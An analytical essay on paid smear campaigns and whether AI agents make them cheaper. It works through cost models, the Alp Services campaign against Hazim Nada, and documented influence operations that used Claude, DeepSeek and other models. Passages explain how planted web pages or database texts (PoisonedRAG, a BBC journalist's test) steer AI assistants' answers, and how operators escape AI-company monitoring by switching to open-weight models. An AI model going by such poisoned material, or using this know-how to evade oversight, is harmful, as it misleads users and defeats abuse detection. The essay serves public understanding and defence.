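In the earlier example, a smear was worth $2,000 to the rival bidder because it raised the chance of a $20,000 profit by ten points. If the operator charges only the cost, the rival would buy at the low total and refuse at the high one, with or without agents. Agents change the decision only for clients who value a smear at less than the old cost but more than the new one. With a ten-point gain, the smallest contract profit that makes a smear worth buying falls from $3,280 to $1,500 with low inputs, and from $48,000 to $33,000 with high ones. Many small contracts fall in the first range, but nobody knows how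 many of the people bidding for them would consider a smear at any price.

A freelancer who spends 40 hours on each target can handle four targets in a month of 160 working hours. If agents cut the work to four hours per target, the same person can handle 40. Output per person rises tenfold, while the cost per job only halves. If few people are willing to do this work, the added capacity could matter more than the lower price.

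The ledger leaves out the time the freelancer would still need to find 40 clients, answer their questions and make the changes they ask for, as Recorded Future's sellers did. An agent could do some of this work, but a client about to commission something shameful, and possibly illegal, may want to deal with a person.

The risk of exposure also grows with the number of jobs. If each job has a 1% chance of exposure, a freelancer has about a 4% chance of being exposed in a month with four jobs and about a 33% chance in a month with 40. One exposure could also expose the other jobs if they share accounts, payment details or a website. A bulk seller therefore risks the whole business rather than a fine for one job, so the $20 in the low column is too small for that seller.

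Payments to sellers of fake engagement aren't easy to trace. Latvia's financial intelligence unit followed ten cryptocurrency payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had made to such sellers, and could trace only four from end to end. The sellers also take small orders. One, thought to be in Britain, received 1,307 payments averaging about $95 over 28 months.

### Musser's cost model

The most careful published estimate of these costs, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), predates agents. It calculates what a propagandist would save by having a language model draft social media posts for a person to approve. Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had little evidence on what human propagandists cost. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms put wages at $1.41 to $9.53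 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of about $0.44 per post.

With a model, the worker reviews drafts instead of writing posts, and some drafts are no good. The model pays off when

(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC is the cost of generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The right-hand side is the cost of a handwritten post. On the left is the cost of reviewing and generating one draft, divided by p because the operator also pays for the rejects.

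At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs about $0.36 per post. If reviewing is six times faster than writing, it costs $0.06 per draft, and the model adds about a cent. When three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs a little over $0.09, which is 74% less. Musser instead drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and found an average saving of about 67%. For a campaign of ten million posts, that is roughly $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

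On average, the model had to produce a usable draft only 25% of the time to break even, with an interval of 12% to 51%. Almost all that uncertainty came from α, the speed of reviewing, which Musser had to take from studies of programmers using AI to write code.

These savings apply only to content. Musser assumed that the operator already had accounts and channels, and noted that maintaining the accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If writing is 20% of a campaign's total cost, cutting the cost of writing by 67% makes the campaign about 13% cheaper.

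### What monitoring does to the sums

Musser also asked whether an AI company could make its model too expensive for propagandists by monitoring for abuse. Each draft has some chance of being detected, and after each detection a worker must spend between half an hour and two hours opening a new account, which costs the operator $6.84 on average. Monitoring hardly mattered when the company caught fewer than one draft in a thousand. If the operator's only alternative was writing by hand, a model whose output was 75% usable remained worthwhile until the company caught about 4% of drafts.

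Open-weight models weaken this deterrent because an operator who keeps getting caught can switch to one. The operator stays with the monitored model only while

P × λ < cost of reviewing and generating a draft × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

where P is the penalty for a detection, λ is the chance of detection per draft, and p₁ and p₂ are the usable shares of the monitored and open models. Suppose 95% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 90% of the open model's. With a draft costing about $0.07, the right-hand side is $0.004. One detection in about 1,700 drafts is then enough to make the operator leave, and leaving adds less than half a cent to the cost of each post. Musser calculated that when an open model was 90% as good, even ideal monitoring would add under $250,000 to a ten-million-post campaign.

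The AI company's monitoring adds almost nothing to the cost of a small smear. Sixty drafts, each with a 1% chance of detection, would lead to 0.6 detections on average and cost the freelancer about $4 in time. That figure covers only the nuisance of opening a new account. If the company publishes what it found, as OpenAI did with the Chinese contractor's work, or passes it to the police, the loss is much larger and belongs in the last part of the cost formula.

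### What has changed since 2023

In Musser's model, a person approves every post, and paying that person accounts for most of the remaining cost. The operator can now leave the reviewer out. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system from commercial tools that wrote posts, made the pictures and videos, published them through fake accounts and logged the results, with no human step after setup. Olejnik and colleagues report that other researchers have used models to judge the output of other models. In Musser's fully automated case, a post cost about a cent instead of $0.44. Musser considered that case unlikely for most campaigns, but plausible for those meant only to distract people, where quality didn't matter.

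Agents also do the tasks that Musser left out, such as researching the target and keeping track of personas, so the savings cover more of the working hours. For small jobs, this is a bigger change than better writing. A campaign against a builder needs perhaps one article and a few dozen comments, which, by Musser's figures, a troll farm worker could write in a day.

Open models have also changed since 2023, when Musser imagined an operator spending $600 to improve one. That spending would pay for itself only in a campaign of more than about 130,000 posts, which is more than anyone would need to smear a builder. But the campaigns that The New York Times described in September ran on Chinese open-weight models, so some operators already find such models good enough. Musser also suspected that operators would choose whatever was easiest to use, even when something else was cheaper. If so, they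 may have adopted open-weight models more for convenience than for cost.

Falling token prices matter least, because the model was never a large part of a campaign's cost. GPT-4's output cost $60 per million tokens when Musser wrote, 120 times what GPT-6 Luna's costs now. But agents use far more tokens than a chatbot writing tweets, because they read so much before writing.

### Cost is not price

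The ledger estimates what an operator spends, which can be far from the price the client pays. Recorded Future's two sellers both offered placement on six of the same websites. The one hired to smear the firm asked more than twice as much for each, for example $1,340 against $600. Some of the difference may reflect the extra risk of running hostile material, but some is probably margin, since both sellers were buying access to the same sites.

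Accounts have a similar mark-up. The seller hired to praise the firm charged $150 for social media accounts and their content, although the codes needed to open the accounts cost cents. The client was paying to avoid setting up the accounts and producing the content.

The gap between the price of a campaign and the cost of its content is widest at the top of the market. The former project manager who spoke to Peruchon put the biggest contracts at €20,000 to €50,000 a month, usually for six months. His agency officially sold campaign management and social media monitoring, and it kept the fake accounts and planted articles off the books. At a few hundred euros an article, €20,000 would buy more than 60 a month. The clients were governments and the heads of large French companies, who paid for contacts, judgement and the agency's silence. Agents don't make any of those cheaper. A client who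 has told an agency what it wants done to an opponent also has good reason not to switch to save 30%.

So prices should fall where clients can compare sellers and stay up where they can't. The forum sellers published price lists, and if one of them halves its production costs, the others will probably have to follow. A firm that negotiates in private with a president's staff can keep the saving. The trade publishes almost no figures, so this is a prediction from ordinary economics, not a finding. Musser argues that private firms have more reason than government propaganda offices to adopt labour-saving tools, because they keep the profit.

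Some campaigns were already very cheap before language models could help. Roberts mentions a case, reported in 2019, in which Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, paid $250 for a Russian troll campaign on Twitter against an activist group that Jigsaw had invented. A client who wanted a few days of abuse could already afford it, so cheaper labour can't have opened that part of the market.

### Campaigns for £50

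Juliet Young, a partner at the London law firm and reputation consultancy Schillings, gave a much lower figure. She said in City AM's *Businesses face wave of AI smear campaigns* that the firm had seen campaigns "started with as little as £50" by people with an internet connection, some technical skill and a motive. Davis later repeated the claim as "less than £50" in an insurance magazine article, *AI-powered smear campaigns pose mounting risk to corporate reputation*.

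Schillings has a commercial interest in the £50 figure. According to its website, it removes damaging material, identifies who is behind it and helps clients rebuild trust, and a company that believes anyone can attack it for £50 is more likely to hire the firm. The figure could still be right, because Schillings sees private cases that never reach a takedown report and the sum fits the prices above. About £50 would cover the accounts, some bought engagement and the model use in the low column of the ledger, but not the cheapest paid article on the 2019 list.

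The figure covers only the start of a campaign, though, and leaves out the time of the person running it. A disgruntled former employee with free evenings might not count that time as a cost, but a freelancer would have to charge more than £50 to cover it unless agents did nearly all the work.

Schillings also reported a 150% rise in smear campaigns against successful businesses and individuals over three years. City AM doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 4 to 10 or from 400 to 1,000, and part of it could come from the firm winning more clients. Young didn't say what a campaign cost to start before AI, so the £50 figure isn't evidence that AI made it cheaper.

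## How a smear harms one person without a large audience

A campaign started for £50 will probably reach few people. An attack on a politician usually fails if few people see it, but a private person's livelihood can depend on a few readers, such as the officials who score the builder's bid, an employer who searches an applicant's name before making an offer, or a bank's compliance officer. An operator can reach them without spreading the allegation widely, so most such campaigns would rank near the bottom of Nimmo's Breakout Scale.

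### A small doubt can be enough

A bank has less reason to tolerate doubt than a voter, who may half believe a rumour and still vote for the candidate. Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year from a trading company and would lose $20 million in fines and legal costs if the company turned out to finance terrorism. Once the chance of that exceeds 0.25% ($50,000 divided by $20 million), the expected loss from keeping the customer for another year is greater than the income. On these invented figures, an officer who thinks an accusation is 99% likely to be false should still close the account.

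Repeating one allegation in several kinds of source makes this worse. Say the officer starts by assuming that one such company in 10,000 finances terrorism, and treats a hostile source as three times as likely to exist if the company is guilty as if it is innocent. One article raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.03%, far below the point at which the bank would act. Four sources that look independent multiply the odds by 81 and raise the estimate to about 0.8%, well above that point. If a single operator produced the article, the blog post, the reference page and the database entry, the officer should count them as one source, but has no easy way to know this.

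The target may never get a chance to answer the smear. A bank can close an account without giving its reasons, and in many countries the law forbids it from telling customers that it has reported a suspicion about them. A politician usually sees the attack and can deny it, but the builder would only get a letter saying that another firm had won the contract.

### Alp Services and Hazim Nada

The best-documented case of this kind is the campaign that the Swiss private intelligence firm Alp Services allegedly ran against the commodities trader Hazim Nada. Nada, an American and Italian citizen, started Lord Energy in 2008 to trade coal, grain, cement and steel, and moved into oil in 2014. His father, the banker Youssef Nada, had been a prominent member of the Muslim Brotherhood. The United States and the United Nations put Youssef on terrorism sanctions lists in 2001 and later removed him. Hazim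 says he was never associated with the Brotherhood.

Mario Brero, an investigator from Geneva, founded Alp. In August 2017 he presented 14 pages of talking points in Abu Dhabi, according to *Alp Services* (2024), a factsheet from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia. The factsheet draws heavily on David Kirkpatrick's reporting for The New Yorker. Brero proposed spreading compromising material about the targets until "they would appear as perverts, corrupts or extremists". The first budget was €1.5 million for four to six months, according to Middle East Monitor (2023), which drew on the same reporting. By June 2020, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had paid at least €5.7 million.

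That comes to about €166,000 a month, several times the €20,000 to €50,000 that the French agency's former project manager gave as the price of the biggest contracts. But the money paid for work against the Brotherhood and Qatar across Europe, and nobody has published how much of it was spent on Nada. If the total were divided evenly among the roughly 1,400 people and organisations that Alp named to Emirati intelligence, it would be about €4,000 each, close to what Recorded Future paid for its test smear. Alp probably did no more than list most of them.

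Nada gives a commercial reason for his own place on the list. In the lawsuit covered by Bloomberg's *Oil Trader Sues UAE Claiming Smear Campaign Bankrupted His Firm*, he alleges that the UAE and its state oil company saw Lord Energy as a threat because it was successfully selling Algerian oil in Asia.

Alp's action plan of February 2018 also called for a "network of trusted journalists and editors" and for alerts to banks. Nada alleges that Alp carried out the plan that year and hired journalists and academics to write that Lord Energy was a front for funding terrorists. Across the whole contract, Alp aimed to publish a hundred articles a year, according to the French news site Mediapart. Some appeared in Mediapart's readers' blogs section, signed by "Tanya Klein", an invented blogger who published 15 posts against the Brotherhood and Qatar between 2018 and 2021. The French magazine Valeurs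 Actuelles quoted Klein calling a Muslim organisation the headquarters of an "Islamist octopus".

Alp also bought source material. In January 2018 it signed a contract with Lorenzo Vidino, an academic at George Washington University who studies Islamism, that included €3,000 for "interesting leads/rumors" about the Brotherhood, according to the Bridge Initiative. Once others repeat it, a rumor bought this way can look like expert opinion.

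Outsiders can read every change to a Wikipedia page but seldom learn when someone was paid to make it. Alp's leaked emails were therefore unusual. HaeB and Kolbe (2023), who write for The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, called them a rare glimpse of the encyclopedia's use in a smear campaign in *Tentacles of Emirates plot attempt to ensnare Wikipedia*.

Nada's banks closed his accounts. He had to keep proving to bankers that his company, Lord Energy, had no connection to his father, and eventually the company could not finance its shipments, according to Middle East Eye's *American oil trader sues UAE and its president*. An oil trader borrows to buy each cargo and repays the loan when the cargo is sold, so it can't survive long without a bank. Lord Energy declared bankruptcy in April 2019, 14 months after the action plan.

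Nada blames the campaign for the bankruptcy. The timing is consistent with that, and Alp planned to alarm banks in particular. But the banks have not publicly explained their decisions, and some might have worried about the Nada name anyway because his father spent years on sanctions lists. In that case, Alp would have given banks that already had doubts a reason to act.

### How the case came out, and where it stands

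Nada learned of the campaign by luck after the bankruptcy, when anonymous hackers sent him files they had taken from Alp. His complaint rests on more than 8,000 of these documents. Several newsrooms reported from the leaked files, and Mediapart, which had unknowingly hosted Tanya Klein, started the EIC network's investigation. The hackers may have left out files that would help Alp.

The UAE, Alp and Vidino had no immediate comment when Nada sued in Washington in January 2024, according to Dawn's *UAE sued in $2.8bn US lawsuit over ‘dark PR’ disinformation op* (2024). In a French-language brochure, Alp Services (2022) describes itself as independent of foreign political influence, says it searches for hidden assets by legal means, and advertises strong local networks of journalists and political analysts. The brochure predates the exposure, so it isn't a response to Nada.

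Nada is suing under laws against falsely disparaging a competitor and wants $2.77 billion, including three times his losses. He first sued the UAE and its president, Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, among others. The amended complaint of August 2024, which OffshoreAlert's *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al* (2024) reproduces, no longer lists the president as a defendant. It lists the state, the Abu Dhabi research company that allegedly acted as its front, Alp, a related firm called Diligence Sàrl, Brero, Vidino and three other people. A second target, the academic Farid Hafez, has also sued Vidino and Alp in the United States, as The Intercept (2024) reported. No published judgment appears to have tested the allegations in either suit.

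Paris prosecutors closed their inquiry in April 2024 because police had repeatedly failed to reach Brero, according to The Brussels Times' *Investigation into Swiss agency accused of espionage closed*. Mediapart's lawyer said nobody had asked the news site for documents or testimony. The prosecutors passed the matter to Switzerland, where federal prosecutors had been investigating Brero and Alp since December 2023, a source told the AFP news agency. Brero's lawyer did not immediately reply to AFP.

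The Swiss investigation has gone further. World Radio Switzerland reported that federal police had raided a Geneva consulting firm in 2023 over a suspected smear campaign for the UAE, and that the country's highest court had now let prosecutors open the seized data. The station didn't name the firm, and the court replaces names with letters in its published judgments, but one judgment from October 2025 closely matches the report. In it, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2025) ruled against two related companies whose offices police had searched in December 2023. The companies have the same legal forms as Alp and Diligence and are very likely those two firms.

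The companies had argued that the seized data contained confidential exchanges with a lawyer. The judges found that the companies had not shown this. Their ruling covers only what investigators may read. The Swiss foreign ministry suspects the larger company of doing intelligence work abroad since at least September 2016 without making the declaration that Swiss law requires. The country's money-laundering office had separately reported funds linked to both companies and to a third entity that might have ties to a foreign secret service. A conviction for undeclared intelligence work would not establish whether anyone lied about Nada.

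### Sham local news sites

Alp's method needed real journalists, academics and a client with millions of euros. A client with less money can use a website made to look like a newspaper. Journalists call such sites "pink slime", after a paste made from meat offcuts. Each site uses the name of a town or city and publishes many ordinary-looking articles, which can make a paid attack look like local reporting.

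*Information wars* (Dinneen, 2026), the second part of a City AM investigation published on 1 October, describes an email exchange with the operator of one such site. He called himself "Anonymous watchman of the freedom of speech, retired". He said he "gladly" took money from Kazakhs, Ukrainian oligarchs and "crypto gambling crooks" to publish stories, and that he considered money as important as truth. The emails are good evidence that someone running a suspected disinformation site openly offers to publish for payment. His list of customers is an anonymous boast, and he may have been joking at the reporter's expense.

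A court case provides firmer evidence of harm. Ovik Mkrtchyan, a financier from Uzbekistan, sued the London Post, an online newspaper, and its owner, Viktor Tokarev, over an article he called "salacious, grave and inherently likely to cause harm". In summer 2026 the High Court in London awarded him more than £220,000 in damages and costs, after hearing evidence that included Dinneen's earlier reporting on these networks. The London Post didn't turn up to argue its side. The award establishes that the publisher was liable for the article, but not that anyone paid for it to appear.

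Such a story can do damage even if few people read the London Post, as long as it comes up when a bank or a business partner searches for Mkrtchyan.

### Search engines and AI assistants

A search for a senator's name has thousands of pages to draw on, so one new hostile article will usually rank low. A search for a small-town builder may have only five, and a sixth can land near the top without any effort by the operator. Researchers call a query on which little reliable material exists a data void, and most private people's names fit that description.

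When an AI assistant searches the web to answer a question, software finds passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The reader sees a fluent paragraph instead of a list of sites, and may not notice when its only source is an anonymous blog.

Experiments suggest that very little planted material can change such an answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added texts to databases of millions of documents and asked language models questions whose answers depended on those databases. Five planted texts per question produced the researchers' chosen false answer about 90% of the time. The researchers put the texts straight into the database, though, while an operator on the open web first has to get a search engine to list the page and rank it.

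Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested that step in February 2026 and described the result in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. He had picked a subject that nobody else had written about, so his page had no competition.

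Assistants do much better where good sources exist. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four popular chatbots on claims spread by a large network of Russian propaganda sites. Only 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation, and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The paper attributes most of those cases to gaps in reliable coverage and reports little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. These results are reassuring about Ukraine, which reporters cover every day, but less so for a builder no reporter has ever written about.

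AI assistants now decline fewer questions and repeat more false claims, which probably hurts private people. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its data to AI developers, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2024 they repeated the false claim 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. In August 2025 they never declined, and they repeated the false claim 35% of the time. NewsGuard attributed the change largely to web search, which lets a chatbot find material on almost any subject, including the builder, even if it previously had no information about her.

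Newer models are much more capable, but the weakness remained in October 2026, when Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the false video about James Talarico. None of these tests involved planting an accusation against a private person, so it is an inference that one blog post could shape an assistant's answer about the builder. Some assistants might refuse to repeat an allegation of crime, or attach a warning to it. A warning would help with a friend or neighbour, but it might not help with a compliance officer, who is looking for reasons to doubt.

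### What a correction leaves behind

An allegation can keep some of its effect even after the target finds it and disproves it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often if the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

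Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections remove most of the effect but not all of it, leaving a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a much larger remaining effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The two analyses covered different studies and made different comparisons, so the safest reading is that some effect usually remains and that its size depends on the circumstances.

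Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when time passed before the correction. Operators try to create the first two conditions by placing an article on a site that looks like a newspaper and having fake accounts repeat it. Secrecy delays the correction, because the target may not find out about the smear for months. Corrections work best when they come from whoever made the claim, but operators who publish under an invented journalist's name won't retract it.

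Chan and colleagues also found that false claims last longer when people have thought of reasons to believe them. An official who reads that the builder doesn't pay her suppliers may think, "So that's how she bids so low." Disproving the article doesn't remove that thought. Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) found that a false claim can affect how people feel about someone even after they stop believing it. Participants read a false claim about a fictional politician and then an immediate correction. Most accepted the correction, but they still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim.

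These experiments measure what people think shortly after reading about strangers, with nothing at stake. A professional with a file and a procedure may respond better to a correction. In the bank example, a correction that removed nine-tenths of the added suspicion would bring the officer's estimate down from 0.8% to about 0.09%, low enough that the bank should keep the account. But the correction has to arrive before the bank closes the account, and Lord Energy went bankrupt before Nada knew about the campaign.

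### When a smear fails

Even Alp's work didn't always succeed. It also targeted Islamic Relief, a large Muslim aid charity, and spread claims that one of its trustees, Heshmat Khalifa, had links to terrorism. The mainstream press did not pick them up, according to The New Arab's *UAE 'financed smear campaign' against Islamic charity by 'hiring Geneva-based hacking firm'*. Brero had more success leaking quotations from Khalifa's old Facebook posts "piece by piece" to journalists. Islamic Relief condemned the posts as hate comments, removed three officials, paid for outside audits and spent months repairing its relations with the British government. Even with millions of euros to spend, Alp got further with something true than with an accusation reporters couldn't substantiate, and most people haven't written anything that would do so much damage.

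The same case shows how hard it is to measure harm. The Bridge Initiative credits Alp's campaign with ending German public funding for Islamic Relief, which had received millions of euros and has had nothing since 2020. But Khalifa's posts alone gave officials a reason to stop the funding, whoever leaked them. Measuring Alp's effect would require knowing what the German government would have done without its campaign.

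An intermediary has a strong incentive to claim credit in such cases. One of the EIC stories, by the Spanish news site infoLibre, describes how Alp persuaded the UAE that jihadism had replaced the separatist group ETA in the Basque Country. A firm willing to tell its client that would presumably not play down its part in a bankruptcy. Nada's case is also a poor guide to how often smears work, because it became famous only after the company collapsed and somebody leaked the files. Nobody has counted the smears that banks or employers read and ignored.

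Exposure can also turn a smear against the client. Nada is claiming $2.77 billion, more than 400 times the €5.7 million that the UAE reportedly paid Alp, although Nada may win nothing. In a hacking case, Ras Al Khaimah, one of the UAE's emirates, won a fraud judgment in England against the aviation executive Farhad Azima, whose hacked emails had appeared online. Azima had the money for years of litigation, and a judge later set the judgment aside, saying the winning side had "obtained judgments by fraud", Bloomberg Law reported.

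The UAE has suffered little political damage. The Bridge Initiative notes that European governments have said little about Alp. When a Dutch member of the European Parliament asked in July 2023 what the EU would do, the answer was that it expected national authorities to deal with the matter. A small client has more to lose. If the council found out that the rival bidder had paid for the article about the builder, the bidder would probably lose the contract and might never win another in that town, but the council would first have to suspect that somebody had paid for the article.

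## Evidence that paid operators use agents now

Alp Services worked against Hazim Nada years before language models could do such a job. To find out whether sellers now use AI agents for this work, it helps to check whether each known case involved a paid operator, an AI agent that carried out several steps by itself, and an attack on a named person.

No public case clearly meets all three criteria. The closest is a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. Its operator was looking for paying customers and invented allegations against an opposition politician.

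Many operators who automate their work run a script that calls a language model at fixed points. Such a script might generate 15 headlines every morning and upload them, which saves a lot of typing, but unlike an agent it doesn't detect a failed post and try something else. A fixed script is therefore partial evidence at most on the second question.

### Earlier stages

STOIC, the Tel Aviv marketing company whose fake accounts Meta removed in 2024, ran a well-documented paid campaign that predates AI agents. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs ordered the campaign and set aside at least $2 million for it, according to CyberScoop. Ynetnews said the newspaper relied on documents and four Israeli officials. The ministry denied involvement.

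AI played a modest part in the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reports that the company used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and the operation's own websites. OpenAI rated none of the five operations it exposed that month above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. CTech reports that the operation had about 2,000 Instagram followers, in addition to the fewer than 500 Facebook followers mentioned earlier. If the $2 million figure is right, the operation cost roughly $800 per follower on Meta's platforms, and the company had bought some of those followers.

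STOIC's accounts posted at more than a dozen members of Congress, including Hakeem Jeffries and Raphael Warnock, urging them to keep funding Israel's military, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel ran fake social media accounts to secure US Congress military funding* (2024). This was covert lobbying, and nobody has shown that STOIC was paid to ruin any of their reputations.

A year later, a seller was using a model for more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that offered "influence-as-a-service" and used Claude to orchestrate more than a hundred bot accounts for its clients. Claude wrote comments and also decided when an account should comment on, like or share another user's post, decisions that a troll farm's shift supervisor used to make. The operator certainly worked for money, but its clients wanted political messages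 spread, and no individual victim is on record. Anthropic did not assign the operation a Breakout category.

### LKM Company's seventy newsrooms

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of them were fully commercial, with a firm selling covert influence.

The larger one published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operator registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them from one shared set-up, using a single Claude account. Some articles were original. Others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political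 slant to suit each country, published under the names of invented reporters.

The network sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different readers, which people campaigning for their own beliefs would be unlikely to do. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the network worked for whoever was paying. It could not confirm any customer, though 318 of the articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly took its government's side in the conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of one another.

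LKM's system wasn't an agent in the strict sense, because people had designed the sequence of steps and the model only wrote the content. The operator instructed the model to use the same format, length and number of links every time so that software could publish the results automatically.

At the $15 that Recorded Future's forum seller charged for a short article in 2019, 8,913 articles would have cost about $134,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, they would cost a little over $900, assuming each took 3,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Yet Anthropic found little observable engagement from real readers and put the operation in Category Two. Anthropic says it caught the network early, before it had built an audience, but the sites had been up for months by then, since its report covers only operations disrupted in December 2025 or later.

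Anthropic notes that companies of this type also sell smear campaigns against individuals, but it doesn't document any by LKM. The sites would have been useful for such a campaign even without regular readers, in the same way as the sham local newspapers described earlier.

### The Malaysian platform

The second commercial case is much closer to a smear for hire. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which sold access to a system for running political campaigns with fake accounts. The company advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" in its own documents but presented the platform to outsiders as a defence against disinformation.

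It managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and had voter and census data for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, which the operator wanted to use to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, registered in May 2026, republished rewritten Malaysian reporting along with articles from Russian and Chinese state media, with the sources removed. The dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but the operator's software produced those numbers and Anthropic could not verify them. Anthropic found no sign that anything had spread to real communities and rated the operation Category Two.

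The operator also made up intelligence dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence of the allegations and found none. It refused the operator's requests, wholly or in part, at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly evoked a psychological operation. These refusals caused some delay, but the operator agreed to milder wording and kept building the same material. Anthropic stopped the project, at least on Claude, by closing the account.

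BBS was selling, but no buyer is on record. The operator pursued a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. This doesn't show that the prime minister was a customer, because a seller might do such a thing as a demonstration or a gift.

The operator built the dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an agent did carry out long chains of work, but that work was software engineering. The software that then ran the accounts appears to have been ordinary automation, with a model rewriting news for it. The case shows a paid service preparing to smear a named person with an agent's help, but there is no report that the dossiers reached the public, so it is unclear whether the smear ever happened.

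### IntelEye's agents

Better evidence of agents at work came from Frenkel and colleagues' article in The New York Times, published on 18 September, which relied on American officials and security researchers. According to ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, investigators traced two of the agent-run campaigns it describes to private Israeli companies.

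One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. According to an American security official, its agents ran thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X that replied to posts about Israel's coming election. Some of their posts supported Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye confirmed most of the details but disputed the purpose. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been testing how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models, to get better at detecting such misuse. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* quotes Sellek as saying that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and gave them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight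 model. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they weren't very successful.

Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, since no candidate would pay for it. It is also consistent with a seller demonstrating the agents, or an operator who wants the argument itself to grow. A researcher could have tested the agents on a simulated network, as Luca Luceri's team did, instead of on real voters during an election. Calling the work defensive proves little either way, because BBS also presented its platform as a defence. Nobody has named a client, so it is still unknown whether anyone paid.

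Sellek's figures mean IntelEye needed ten accounts for each one that worked, almost twice the replacement rate in the high column of the earlier ledger. At the average prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, 10,000 accounts would cost about €100 on Instagram or €900 on Facebook, so even that failure rate would be affordable. Sellek's figures also conflict with the officials' description of agents opening accounts by themselves. If the company had to buy accounts, sellers were still doing one of the tasks that agents had supposedly taken over.

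The officials traced the other Israeli campaign to a second private company. This shows it was commercial in origin, but not that a client ordered it or that it attacked anyone.

### Meta's Israeli network

Meta's August 2026 report, published three weeks before the Times article, describes a network from Israel that is more clearly for hire. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles, and the operators spent only around $100 on advertisements. Meta believes they were probably working for several clients, because the campaigns had little in common except the method. They attacked Islam and immigration in France, criticised the government in Angola, and took partisan sides in Togo and Gabon.

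The operators called the method "Mother-Child". A main account posed as a local news source, activist or religious group, and clusters of cheap automated accounts commented under its posts to lift them in the platform's rankings. The software sent each post to a commercial AI service, which wrote a relevant comment. The network created brands to criticise candidates before France's municipal elections, and a small cluster also commented on New York's mayoral race. The list of countries closely matches the places where investigators have reported BlackCore's methods, including Angola, where The Citizen Lab studied a campaign. Meta may well be describing the same operation, but it names no company.

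A comment generator that reads a post and replies to it is more flexible than a fixed batch of headlines, but it still repeats one small task. Meta made a similar distinction. It found some form of generative AI in every network in the report and called the automated pipelines perhaps the most significant technical development. However, it wrote that it had not yet seen agents that plan, act and adapt "deployed extensively at scale by threat actors".

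### Is the Iranian network the same one?

The Times and Meta both describe an Iranian campaign aimed at Americans in the first half of 2026. If they mean the same network, Meta's figures can be used to check what the officials said about agents. The two reports seem to conflict, because Meta lists 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts and The Times describes hundreds of agents.

| | Meta, August 2026 | The New York Times, September 2026 |
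|---|---|---|
| Followers | About 79,400 | Nearly 80,000 |
| Personas | Activists, students and designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta | Ordinary Americans in major cities |
| Content | Memes, anti-Republican views | Popular memes, anti-Republican views |
| Tactics | Tagging journalists and politicians | Tagging journalists and politicians |
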